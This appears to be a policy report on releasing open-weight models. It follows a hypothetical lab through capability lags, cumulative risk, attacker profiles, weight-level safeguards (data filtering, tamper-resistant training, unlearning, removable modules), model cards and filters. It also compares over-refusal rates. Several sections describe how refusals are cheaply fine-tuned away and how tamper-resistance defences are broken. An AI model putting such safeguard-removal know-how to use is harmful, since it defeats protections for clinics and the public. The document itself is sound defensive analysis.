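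Much of the difference between estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones comes from the skill each estimate measures. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, was about two months behind the best publicly available closed model in general ability. But AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched a closed model from June on simulated cyberattacks, a lag of about five months. A laboratory that used the general figure to predict when open models would reach a certain level of hacking skill would expect them too early.

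The lag also tends to be greater on longer tasks, as AISI's two figures suggest, though AISI considers the evidence from simulated networks weaker because it used fewer of them. The security company Irregular offers an explanation in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*: the strongest closed models lead less in basic knowledge than in working reliably through a long operation and recovering from setbacks.

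Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. These lags may have changed since, but the difference between them is a good reason to distrust a developer's own comparisons. Z.ai, for example, placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) wrote a new programming test and found that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on it than the older Opus 4.6.

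Finally, the estimates use different start and end dates. AISI measures from the release of a closed model to the release of an open one that matches it. Raschka does this too, which gives the 64 days for Kimi, but he also counts up to the day he was writing, which gives 93. Neither model changed during the extra 29 days. He counts only closed models that the public could use and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

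A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability when closed models are improving quickly. One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In tests reported by NIST, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and the leading American models 28.5. GLM-5.2, the best open model a short time earlier, had completed 11. A model a few months behind might therefore get only about halfway through an attack that the leading models nearly finish.

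The lag in cyber ability matters most for Larkfield. Since its model roughly matches the leading open-weight models, companies that host closed models have probably been dealing with similar abilities for several months. Larkfield could learn what to expect from any misuse reports they have published. But its own model may not cause exactly the same problems, because the hosts could ban the people they caught.

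### When many small additions become large

Comparing each new model with the best existing open one allows small increases in risk to add up to a large one. Suppose every laboratory agrees to publish a model only if it adds no more than five successful break-ins per hundred attempts to what the best existing open model allows. Larkfield's model raises the number from 31 to 36 and passes. The next laboratory compares its model with Larkfield's, raises the number to 41 and passes too. After ten such releases, criminals could be succeeding in 81 of every hundred attempts, even though every laboratory truthfully reported a small increase.

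Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise releasers to consider total risk as well as marginal risk, in case a series of releases gradually reaches a dangerous level without any obvious jump. Measurement error makes this more likely, since some of their own results were uncertain by several points. If each laboratory treats a three-point increase as noise, ten releases can add thirty points without anybody reporting an increase.

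A releaser could argue that it is responsible only for its own five points and that a rival would soon add those anyway, but neither argument is a reason to ignore the total. If a rival would publish an equally capable model three months later, Larkfield's release accounts for three months of the extra break-ins, or about 25 clinics instead of 100 a year. Larkfield's staff can still see that their rivals are making the same comparison, so they can foresee where the series of releases is heading even though their own step is small.

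Developers can fix this by measuring each release against a fixed baseline as well as against the latest open model. Larkfield could report that its model allows 5 more break-ins than existing open models do and 32 more than people could carry out without AI. The second figure would keep growing with each release, so clinics and governments could see that the danger was increasing. They could also use it to set a threshold for release in advance.

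The total can also fall if defences improve. Suppose clinics install better software and the same tools now get intruders into only 15 networks. A fixed comparison that left out these new defences would overstate the danger, which is why Kapoor and colleagues include the ease of defence in their method. Cumulative risk is therefore a good objection to publishing a series of models while nobody checks whether the clinics are keeping up, but it does not show that every small addition is wrong.

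### Which misusers to test for

Test results also depend on who the testers assume will use the model. A model that saves an expert months of work may not help a novice at all. Zhang argues that laboratories too often leave these assumptions vague, and proposes that they describe the likely attacker before testing. He compares this to medical trials, in which researchers write down how they will analyse the data before they collect it.

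He derived the six attributes in his scheme from research on terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity. The table applies them to the man who blackmailed the dental patients and to the attacker Wallace and colleagues imagined. The blackmailer's details are invented.

| Attribute | The blackmailer | The attacker in the gpt-oss study |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Can run a downloaded model | Understands machine learning well |
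| Prior knowledge of the subject | Knows nothing about clinic software | Can collect specialised training data |
| Organisational capacity | Works alone | Not stated |
| Operational infrastructure | A home computer and rented chips | Strong systems for training models |
| Financial capacity | A few thousand dollars | At least $1 million for computing |
| Time horizon | A few weeks | Not stated |

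Even a careful study leaves two of the six attributes unspecified, which supports Zhang's complaint. These gaps matter because a lone attacker with a month and a team with two years might get very different results from the same budget.

The table also shows why testing for one profile is not enough. The blackmailer relied on a more skilled stranger to remove the refusals, so Larkfield should assume that a skilled person prepares the model and an unskilled one uses it. A test that gave novices the model with its refusals in place would miss this combination.

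Larkfield cannot use Zhang's scheme to find out how many such people exist or what they want. Laboratories can use it to state their assumptions so that others can check them, but it is not yet clear whether those that do so predict misuse better. More immediately, it could help two laboratories discover that their results disagree only because one had imagined a student and the other a foreign intelligence service.

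Proportional evaluation means matching the amount of testing to how much harm a model might do, how close it is to the best open models and how uncertain the first results are. Requiring a million-dollar attack simulation for every small model would be unreasonable, but a leading model needs more than an afternoon of trial prompts before release. A laboratory can begin with cheap tests and pay for expensive ones only if the early results are worrying.

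Some tests cost little to run. AISI estimated that one attempt at a long simulated attack cost about $46 in computing for GLM-5.2, so ten attempts would cost less than $500. Experts need much longer to build realistic simulations, but laboratories can share them. A small company can therefore hardly claim that it could not afford to check whether its model was near the dangerous range. If the model performs well below existing open models, the company can reasonably stop testing. If it performs as well or better, the company should remove the model's refusals, strengthen its dangerous abilities and invite outsiders to test the modified model.

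Larkfield's main model clearly needs the full process. Its laptop version probably needs less, if the early tests confirm that it is no more capable than similar models already available. But its size alone should not exempt it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware trailed the best models by a year or less, so a laptop model may soon have abilities that only the largest models have now.

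### What Larkfield can foresee

Whether misuse is foreseeable depends on which kinds a reasonable laboratory would expect, and how confidently. Like the roofer, Larkfield does not need to foresee the particular crime.

Larkfield can be practically certain that somebody will publish a version of its model without refusals and that scammers will use the model to write letters. The record is so consistent that Larkfield could not credibly claim to be surprised. It has much less reason to expect people to make sexual images, because its model produces text and software, but a lab releasing an image model would have strong reason to expect them.

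Break-ins at clinics are also foreseeable if Larkfield's tests show that the model can carry them out. They would be foreseeable even if Larkfield had skipped the tests, because other laboratories had already found this ability in models of about the same level. Larkfield might reasonably estimate that there will be dozens or hundreds of break-ins a year, not thousands, and explain why, but any more exact number would be a guess. A rough estimate like this is enough to justify a $300,000 delay that protects many clinics, but not to decide a close case, in which a precaution costs nearly as much as the harm it is likely to prevent.

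No laboratory can predict that its model will cause an epidemic, but Larkfield can test whether its model gives novices meaningful help with known biological threats. If it does, an epidemic is a foreseeable result of publishing the model, even if an unlikely one. If worst-case tests find no such ability and comparable models are already available, Larkfield can reasonably treat the added risk as small, but not as zero.

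Some misuse will surprise everyone. Kapoor and colleagues admit that their method covers only known kinds of risk. Nobody should blame Larkfield for failing to predict a crime that depends on a tool invented two years later. But Larkfield can predict that attackers' tools will improve in general while the published weights stay the same, so it should not publish a model that is safe only by a narrow margin on the day of release. If the release is delayed from next month to next summer, Larkfield should run its tests again.

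## Which safeguards survive in the weights

Larkfield can expect somebody to strip its model's refusals, but it owes future victims a safeguard against this only if an effective one exists. A safeguard inside the weights is less dependable than a patch to the clinics' software, because the misuser has his own copy of the model and can keep retraining it for as long as he likes.

Most safeguards that researchers have tried to build into models do not last. Someone who would hold only the misuser responsible could therefore argue that none will. The main exception is keeping dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, but even this only makes misuse harder.

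### Why refusals are weak

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous collection of text. The developer then adjusts its behaviour in a much shorter stage called post-training, which includes teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. Rathi and Radford (2026) explain in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that post-training mostly draws out abilities that pretraining has already created. A model that refuses a question about growing a virus may well have learned the answer. If so, someone can retrain it to stop refusing without teaching it any virology.

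In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably such retraining works. They tampered with 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters in nine ways, and considered only attacks that preserved at least 90% of a model's score on a test of general ability. They scored the models' responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for specific and convincing help. For every model, the most harmful attack scored above 0.74, including the five models that other researchers had hardened against misuse.

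A safeguard that survived ordinary fine-tuning would help a clinic avoid weakening its model's refusals by accident, even if it did nothing to stop the blackmailer. Refusal training is still worth doing to stop casual misusers, but Larkfield should ignore it when estimating what a determined attacker could do.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A model without knowledge of bombs is unlikely to help a bomb maker, even if it never refuses. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, gives this reason for filtering pretraining data in its post *Deep Ignorance*. The group tested the idea with Britain's AI Security Institute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on all the text, and others on versions from which the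 researchers had removed material on dangerous biology. To avoid working with real weapons knowledge, they tested the models on a harmless stand-in, a public set of questions about subjects such as modifying viruses.

Their filter has two stages:

1. A program checks every document for words on a list, such as "pathogen". A language model had compiled the list from 24,453 documents on risky biology. More than 90% of documents pass at this stage.
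2. A small classifier, which the researchers trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, reads the rest and decides which are really about the dangerous subjects.

Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computing power used to train a model. The share should be smaller for a larger model trained on the same text, because training takes more computing power while filtering takes the same amount.

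The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught, about 8% of the pretraining text. Most of that text was probably harmless, but the models' scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading did not noticeably fall.

The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because they had learned test-taking strategies. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

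The researchers then retrained the models, as an attacker might, on the kind of material they had filtered out. The filtered models substantially resisted this for 10,000 steps (updates to the weights) and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much retraining as the post-training defences in the same study withstood. Retraining on unrelated text restored none of the missing knowledge, so the clinic could fine-tune a filtered model without accidentally making it dangerous.

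### What a filter costs an attacker

Ten thousand steps cost little to run. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attacker with suitable data could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard for less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands.

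They expect the data to be the greater obstacle. The questions and documents for their experiment, and similar sets for other subjects, cost more than $200,000 to produce. Collecting good material for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require an expert. If so, the filter would stop a novice but not a well-funded team, which needs the model's help less. But nobody yet knows how good the data has to be, and one expert could retrain the model and publish the result for novices.

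An attacker can also supply the missing knowledge when using the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models, with each question, a summary of a scientific paper containing the answer. The filtered models had not learned the biology in training, but with the summaries they did well, as the unfiltered model did.

This limitation may matter less than it seems, because people who can find the right passage can usually read it themselves. It matters more if the model does the searching. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts find better answers online than novices do, and models that know a subject may likewise find better answers than models that don't. As far as they know, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

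Filtering training data works better on knowledge than on behaviour. Models trained on text without insults and abuse do not consistently resist retraining better than other models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a few documents, whereas a model can be abusive without knowing anything in particular. A filter would therefore do little against harassment or scam letters, which are among the most predictable misuses.

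### Evidence from other models

Researchers at Anthropic independently reached a similar result. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. This lowered accuracy on a test of harmful abilities by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline and preserved useful abilities. But Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's work on gpt-oss. Such results are hard to compare because developers rarely disclose how much text they removed or how.

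Rathi and Radford filtered training data more precisely by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, the largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power only about thirtyfold.

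Those figures measure how much the models failed to learn. The results were less impressive for how hard it was to teach them the knowledge later. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much text as reversing an unlearning method, which tries to delete knowledge after pretraining. It took only 1.5 times as much when the researchers had filtered whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did. The advantage of filtering over other defences therefore depends heavily on the filter and on the defence it is compared with.

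The experiment removed one worry, that a model might need to understand a danger to refuse requests about it. After refusal training, the models whose training data had individual tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, while refusing few ordinary ones. The model whose data had whole documents removed did much worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

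Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein models, which learn from protein sequences and help biologists predict the effects of mutations. These models are small, and their developers usually publish the weights. The researchers trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. As model size increased, the filtered versions improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

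Retraining on the missing proteins then restored nearly all the lost ability. Even for the largest model, this took at most 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost about $80. Most viral protein sequences are public, so an attacker would not face the data problem that might protect a language model.

In both these studies, filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Maiwald and colleagues also found that larger models cost more to retrain, and they think the cost might eventually become a serious obstacle. That is only a hopeful guess so far, because their models and Rathi and Radford's were smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is about 17 times larger than the *Deep Ignorance* models.

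### Training a model to resist tampering

Filtering can't help a laboratory that has already pretrained its model, so several groups have tried to harden finished models. In one approach, tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack on the model and then adjusts the original weights so that the attack would achieve less.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced the best-known version, TAR, and described it as the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks tried against it. Within months, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) showed that TAR was much less durable than it had seemed. Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks five times each, changing little except the random variation between runs. TAR had initially reduced the model's score on dangerous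 biology to about 25%, the same as guessing. For each attack, the most successful of the five runs brought the score back above 60%, close to its level before TAR. Another defence, RepNoise, failed in much the same way.

TAR also damaged the model. Qi and colleagues measured these changes in the later of two versions:

| Test | Before TAR | After TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 65.7% | 55.0% |
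| School mathematics problems | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Writing short programs | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Complying with harmful requests on a general test | 22.2% | 32.2% |

The model often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also complied with more of the harmful requests in the general test, perhaps because the new training had partly overwritten its refusals. Testing only for dangerous biology would not have revealed either problem.

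Qi and colleagues suggest that developers make narrower claims, as the makers of safes do. One standard rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover explosives or longer attacks, but buyers know what protection they are getting. Developers could similarly report which kinds of retraining their models withstood, for how long and at what cost.

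Defences have multiplied since then. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen of them. Most try to prevent the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others let it learn but try to make its general ability collapse in the process, leaving the attacker with a useless model. Both approaches still face the same basic problem. The developer has to prepare for a limited attack before release, whereas the attacker can see the finished weights and decide how long to train.

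Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to four models and continued the same attack for longer. In all 72 defended runs, the model ended more harmful than it began. Still, one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general ability. In one group of runs, however, all six defended models ended almost exactly as harmful as the undefended one.

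Casper and colleagues observe the same gap across the field. Developers of defences often report that a model resists thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile training, but when other researchers test the defences, the best last only several hundred steps. A laboratory that relies on such a defence should therefore have someone else try to break it.

### Unlearning

Unlearning aims to remove specific knowledge from a finished model. Typically, the developer trains the model to scramble the internal patterns that dangerous text produces while preserving those that harmless text produces. This takes far less compute than pretraining again, and it can work well on an unmodified model. On some multiple-choice tests in *Deep Ignorance*, a related method called circuit-breaking suppressed dangerous knowledge better than filtering did.

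Unlearning and circuit-breaking often leave dangerous knowledge in the weights. Rathi and Radford found that an unlearned model recovered its medical ability almost immediately when they started retraining it, whereas models trained on filtered data recovered gradually. O'Brien and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid circuit-breaking. A hospital adapting such a model might therefore restore the dangerous knowledge without knowing that the model had ever had it.

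Circuit-breaking is more useful when combined with filtering. It made the filtered models more resistant to some attacks and stopped them from using a dangerous passage included in the prompt. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the passage.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on false information about dangerous biology, hoping that an attacker would have to correct it before adding the truth. This had no clear benefit over filtering and in some cases raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions, possibly because the false documents exposed them to the subject.

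### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering the training data leaves the developer with only a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge, even for users with a good reason to need it, such as a vaccine laboratory. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes a method called GRAM that would let the developer keep versions with and without that knowledge. GRAM adds a small module to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology modules learn from all of them, while the general part of the model learns from only some. The developer can later delete the virology modules, which removes most of the model's virology knowledge.

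In one study, a model with 800 million parameters had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Switching each module on or off gives 16 versions from one training run. Deleting a module removed the model's knowledge of that subject about as well as filtering the training data would have, with little effect on its other knowledge. The results held in models of up to 5 billion parameters, and the difference between having a module and lacking it grew with model size.

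A laboratory could release a model's weights without the virology module and offer the complete version to vetted researchers through an API. This would answer one of the strongest objections to filtering, that it denies useful knowledge to honest people.

But the durability test was much easier to pass than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues gave their attacker about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of the amount used in that study, and they expect that a better-equipped attacker would recover some of the knowledge. They also measured how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could help someone complete a task. Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, its general-audience account of the joint research, that it has not used the method in any of its Claude models and may never do so.

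### Problems without a solution

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. They range well beyond safeguards in the weights, and fall into five groups:

| Area | What researchers do not yet know how to do |
|---|---|
| Training data | Predict which harms filtering prevents; filter accurately across languages, images and huge datasets; tell when dangerous abilities will emerge from harmless text |
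| Training methods | Make unlearning last; change a model's beliefs without side effects; stop a model from using harmful information it looks up |
| Tests | Agree on rigorous common tests; choose realistic worst-case attacks; find the important attacks without trying them all; check thousands of published models |
| Staged release | Keep outsiders from reconstructing the withheld part of a model; run a divided model quickly enough; tie a large model to approved hardware or encrypt it |
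| Tracing | Reliably identify a model, establish what it derives from and verify how its developer trained it |

In a "divided model", the developer gives users some of the layers and runs the others on its own servers. Casper and colleagues present this as an intermediate step, since users cannot run the whole model themselves. Encryption is further from practical use, because current methods work only on models with up to tens of millions of parameters.

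The most basic uncertainty is whether any safeguard in the weights can be strong enough to matter. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps of retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that it is unclear whether the difficulty of finding suitable data offsets this. A law that required Larkfield to publish only tamper-proof models would therefore amount to a ban on publishing. Larkfield could meet a requirement to make certain kinds of tampering harder, but only where dangerous knowledge can be separated from useful knowledge.

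### Biology and hacking

Dangerous biology is easier to separate because much of it consists of specific facts and procedures that most people never need. A model can explain photosynthesis, summarise a patient's notes or write a school lesson on viruses without knowing how to make a particular virus spread more easily. That information appears in relatively few documents, and a model that has never seen them may have trouble working it out. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for this when they left only some viruses, such as those that infect humans, out of the training data. Their models did worse mainly on the omitted families, so they had not simply inferred the missing knowledge from the remaining viruses.

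Filtering does not perfectly separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge. Rathi and Radford's filter slightly reduced ordinary biological knowledge along with medicine, and a vaccine researcher needs some of the same facts as a bioterrorist. The researcher can give a filtered model the relevant papers. An attacker can do the same, but he has to know which papers to look for and how to carry out what they describe.

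Hacking depends much more on general skill. Suppose the dental clinics' software checks a user's password at login but doesn't check whether he may open a particular patient's file. A programmer repairing this mistake and a blackmailer exploiting it both have to notice that one user could read another's records. Even if Larkfield removed every hacking manual from its training data, a model that was good at repairing software would still have learned from ordinary code how to find the flaw.

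Removing more would soon defeat the model's purpose. Larkfield's customers want it to understand networks, passwords and common programming errors, and hospital security teams want it to attack their own systems before somebody else does. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit hacking without harming defence. Anthropic warns that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

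The results for GRAM's cybersecurity module do not show whether the method works for hacking. Roland and colleagues trained the module on academic cybersecurity papers, and deleting it made the model worse at predicting such papers. But the general part of the model still trained on a large amount of ordinary code, which would supply much of the skill needed to find the clinic's flaw. To show that the method works, researchers would have to test whether a model without the module could still break into a system, and whether it could still repair one.

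To guard against hacking, the releaser should put most of its effort into precautions outside the weights, such as reporting flaws and giving defenders early access. It has more reason to limit what the model learns about biology, because defences there take much longer to develop.

### What to expect of a releaser

The measures differ enough in cost and supporting evidence that a single standard for all open-weight models would be a mistake. In the ranking below, a high-risk model is one that might give a novice meaningful help with a serious biological threat after someone removes its refusals.

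| Measure | When it is reasonable to expect it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Now, for general models | It is cheap and stops casual misusers |
| Removing child sexual abuse images from training data | Now, for image models | Nobody has a legitimate need for a model to learn from them |
| Reporting which attacks a safeguard withstood | Now, whenever a developer claims that it is durable | Independent tests have overturned such claims |
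| Filtering dangerous biology from pretraining data | For high-risk models | It adds little to the cost of training and resists retraining better than the alternatives |
| Circuit-breaking on top of a filter | For high-risk models, if tests show little damage | It helps against some attacks, but not on its own |
| Tamper-resistant training and unlearning as the main defence | Still research | Modest retraining usually defeats them |
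| Removable modules | Still research | Nobody has tested them on a leading model or against a strong attacker |
| Filtering out hacking skill | Still research | It may remove the ability to repair software as well |

Even reporting the results of attacks would improve on common practice. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) observed that public disclosures did not suggest that leading open-weight developers rigorously tested their models' safety. OpenAI and Thinking Machines have since described tests on versions of their models that comply with harmful requests, but a releaser that advertises a safeguard should also disclose how much effort was needed to break it.

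Filtering is the only demanding measure on the list with good evidence behind it, and it has to be done before pretraining. Larkfield plans to publish next month and has already pretrained its model, so it could add a filter only by retraining from scratch. That would be unreasonable to require for most models. But if worst-case tests showed that Larkfield's model gave novices substantially more help with biological weapons than existing open models do, refusals or unlearning could not fix the problem. Larkfield would have to keep the weights private, at least until it had trained a filtered replacement.

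The choice is much easier for Larkfield's next model. If the computing power for pretraining costs $20 million, a filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* would add about $166,000, plus the time of the experts who label examples and check the results. Larkfield would have to commit to filtering before it had a model to test, so it would have to judge the danger from the model's planned size and from what similar models can do.

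The filter will achieve less if another laboratory has already published an equally capable model with the same knowledge of biology, because an attacker will use that one. The case for filtering is therefore strongest for the laboratory about to publish the most capable open model in biology. Laboratories just behind it also have a reason to filter, because theirs could otherwise be the first unfiltered model at that level, and an attacker needs only one.

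## Documents and tools to supply with the weights

Larkfield has already trained its model and can change little in the weights before next month, but it can still choose what to publish with them. A clinic that downloads the model needs to know what the model does badly, and hospital security teams need to know what attackers will be able to do with it. Larkfield will have learned much of this from its own tests, and writing it down takes very little work compared with training.

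### What a model card should contain

A model card is a developer's description of a released model, usually including its size, licence and test scores. A risk entry is worth including if it could change what some reader does. Larkfield's card might contain the following. All the figures are invented, and those for break-ins without refusals come from the earlier practice networks.

| Entry | What Larkfield might write | Who could act on it |
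|---|---|---|
| Tests with and without safeguards | Novices entered 12 of 100 practice networks with refusals in place and 36 without them | Security teams, which should prepare for 36 |
| Baselines | The best existing open model allowed 31 break-ins, and ordinary tools without AI allowed 4 | Governments and laboratories watching the total risk |
| Foreseen misuse | Break-ins at small organisations, scam letters | Clinics and banks |
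| Untested areas | Refusals in Yoruba, attacks on factory equipment | Anyone planning to use the model there |
| Known failures | Invents drug doses when it has no source to consult | A clinic, which can forbid that use |
| Effects of fine-tuning | After training on 5,000 harmless medical notes, refusals of harmful requests fell from 94% to 71% | Downstream developers, who should test again |
| Contact for reports | An address that staff check daily | Researchers and victims |

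A contact for reporting misuse matters more for open weights than for a hosted model, because a releaser that cannot monitor use learns about misuse mainly from other people. Very little information about misuse is public. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) summarises a review of 13 developers, which found that we know more than ever about how people use foundation models, but not how common harms and serious incidents are.

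De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, suggests encouraging or requiring developers to label the offensive abilities they find in testing. A label helps most when it includes a number and a comparison, because a warning like "may assist with cyberattacks" is true of almost any capable model.

### What developers publish now

OpenAI's gpt-oss model card is a good example of detailed documentation. It gives results for the released model, copies trained to be harmful, and named competing models. It also discloses that on one biology test the competing models had neither web access nor harmful training, so readers can see that the comparison was uneven.

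The card is equally specific about ordinary weaknesses. In one test, a user tried to make the model write "access granted" against its instructions. The smaller gpt-oss model resisted 64% of the time, compared with 92% for OpenAI's closed o4-mini. A company building a customer service agent would know from this result not to rely on instructions alone.

Three outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the worst-case tests. OpenAI acted on 11 and explained why it had rejected three of the urgent ones. One reviewer, the non-profit AI evaluator METR, assessed only the method in its *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) and took no position on whether OpenAI should have published the weights.

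Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) is much shorter. The day after the release, the programmer Simon Willison complained about this in *Inkling* (2026), where he found "almost nothing of interest" in the accompanying document on training data, though he liked much else about the release. Though short, the card gives deployers information they need. It warns that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests phrased indirectly or as role-play, and it recommends adding filters. But it gives no scores for dangerous abilities, so a hospital security team cannot use it to learn how good Inkling is at breaking into networks.

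The leading Chinese developers publish risk information unevenly, and much of what is known comes from outsiders. Moonshot released a technical report with the weights of Kimi K3, but NVIDIA, which hosts the model, lists the size and origin of its training data and the nature of its testing data as undisclosed. British and American government testers examined K3's hacking ability before the weights were released (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, they found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

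Moonshot was more forthcoming about Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the announcement a launch post rather than a technical report, but says it is unusually open about how Moonshot tested the model's skill at writing attacks and then deliberately reduced it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot did this by cutting hacking data. The cuts may have weakened the model, but it still matched a closed model from June in AISI's simulated cyberattacks. A security team needs to know how much ability remains, and a developer that reports only how much it removed can leave readers too confident.

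CAISI found that the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 allowed the model to help develop attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. The safeguards appeared more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying) than those of other Chinese open models CAISI had tested.

CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, has tested models from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen series and Z.ai. In July 2025 it rated nine of 15 models as medium risk. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of CAICT's published results don't name the models. A clinic can't use those results to check the model it plans to run.

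Developers outside China are secretive too. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored developers in several countries, including Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time, and the average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year. New questions and newly included companies may explain some of the fall. Developers were most secretive about training data, computing power and what happens after release.

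### Filters

Developers traditionally build a filter for a model's inputs and outputs by collecting thousands of examples, labelling them safe or unsafe, and training a small model to tell them apart. The filter is trained on the labels but not on the rules behind them, so changing a rule means labelling and training again.

OpenAI published a more flexible kind of filter in October 2025. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the deployer writes a policy in ordinary language, and the filter reads it with each message, gives a verdict and shows its reasoning. A clinic could allow questions about overdoses that a school would want to send to a counsellor. Either could change its policy by editing the text.

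The gpt-oss-safeguard filter makes many mistakes. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a hard test in which the filter had to apply several policies to each message and get every verdict right. The larger version did so 46% of the time and the smaller one 44%, compared with about 32% for the ordinary gpt-oss models. On an easier test with public data, both scored 83% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. OpenAI also found that a filter trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better, and that gpt-oss-safeguard is too slow and expensive to check everything on a large platform. For its own services, the company often uses small, fast filters to select messages for closer review.

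False alarms can make a filter useless even when it catches most of the dangerous messages. Suppose pupils in a school system send a chatbot 10,000 messages a week, and 20 suggest that a child is in danger. A filter that catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would send the counsellors 16 real cases and about 100 false ones, which they could read in a morning. If it wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, they would get about 1,000 false alarms a week and soon stop checking the flagged messages.

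Releasers should therefore report how a filter performs with their own model, using tests that differ only in whether the filter is on. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared K3 on Moonshot's service, which has a filter, with the published weights, which do not. But step-by-step reasoning was switched on only for the first version, so a difference between the two would not by itself show what the filter contributed.

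### Tests for downstream developers

A releaser can also supply the tests it used, in a form that others can run. The clinic would run them before and after fine-tuning the model on its own records, so that it could detect any drop in refusals before patients used the model.

The tests should pair harmful requests with harmless ones that look similar, as Thinking Machines did in its own evaluation. The Inkling card shows why both halves matter:

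| Model | Score on harmful requests | Score on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 98.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.0% | 55.1% |

A clinic that saw only the first column would choose Claude Fable 5, and might then find that it turned away many legitimate questions.

Easy tests are also misleading. The larger gpt-oss model answered safely every time on OpenAI's older set of requests for help with non-violent crime, but only 69% of the time on a newer set based on longer, more realistic conversations.

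Even a perfect result on a hard test leaves some doubt. If a model fails 3% of the time, the probability that it passes 100 independent prompts in a row is

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so about one such model in twenty would look flawless. A releaser should tell small deployers this, since they are likely to run short tests and may take a pass as proof of safety. It should also keep some tests private, because anyone can train a model to pass the public ones.

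### Watermarks on output

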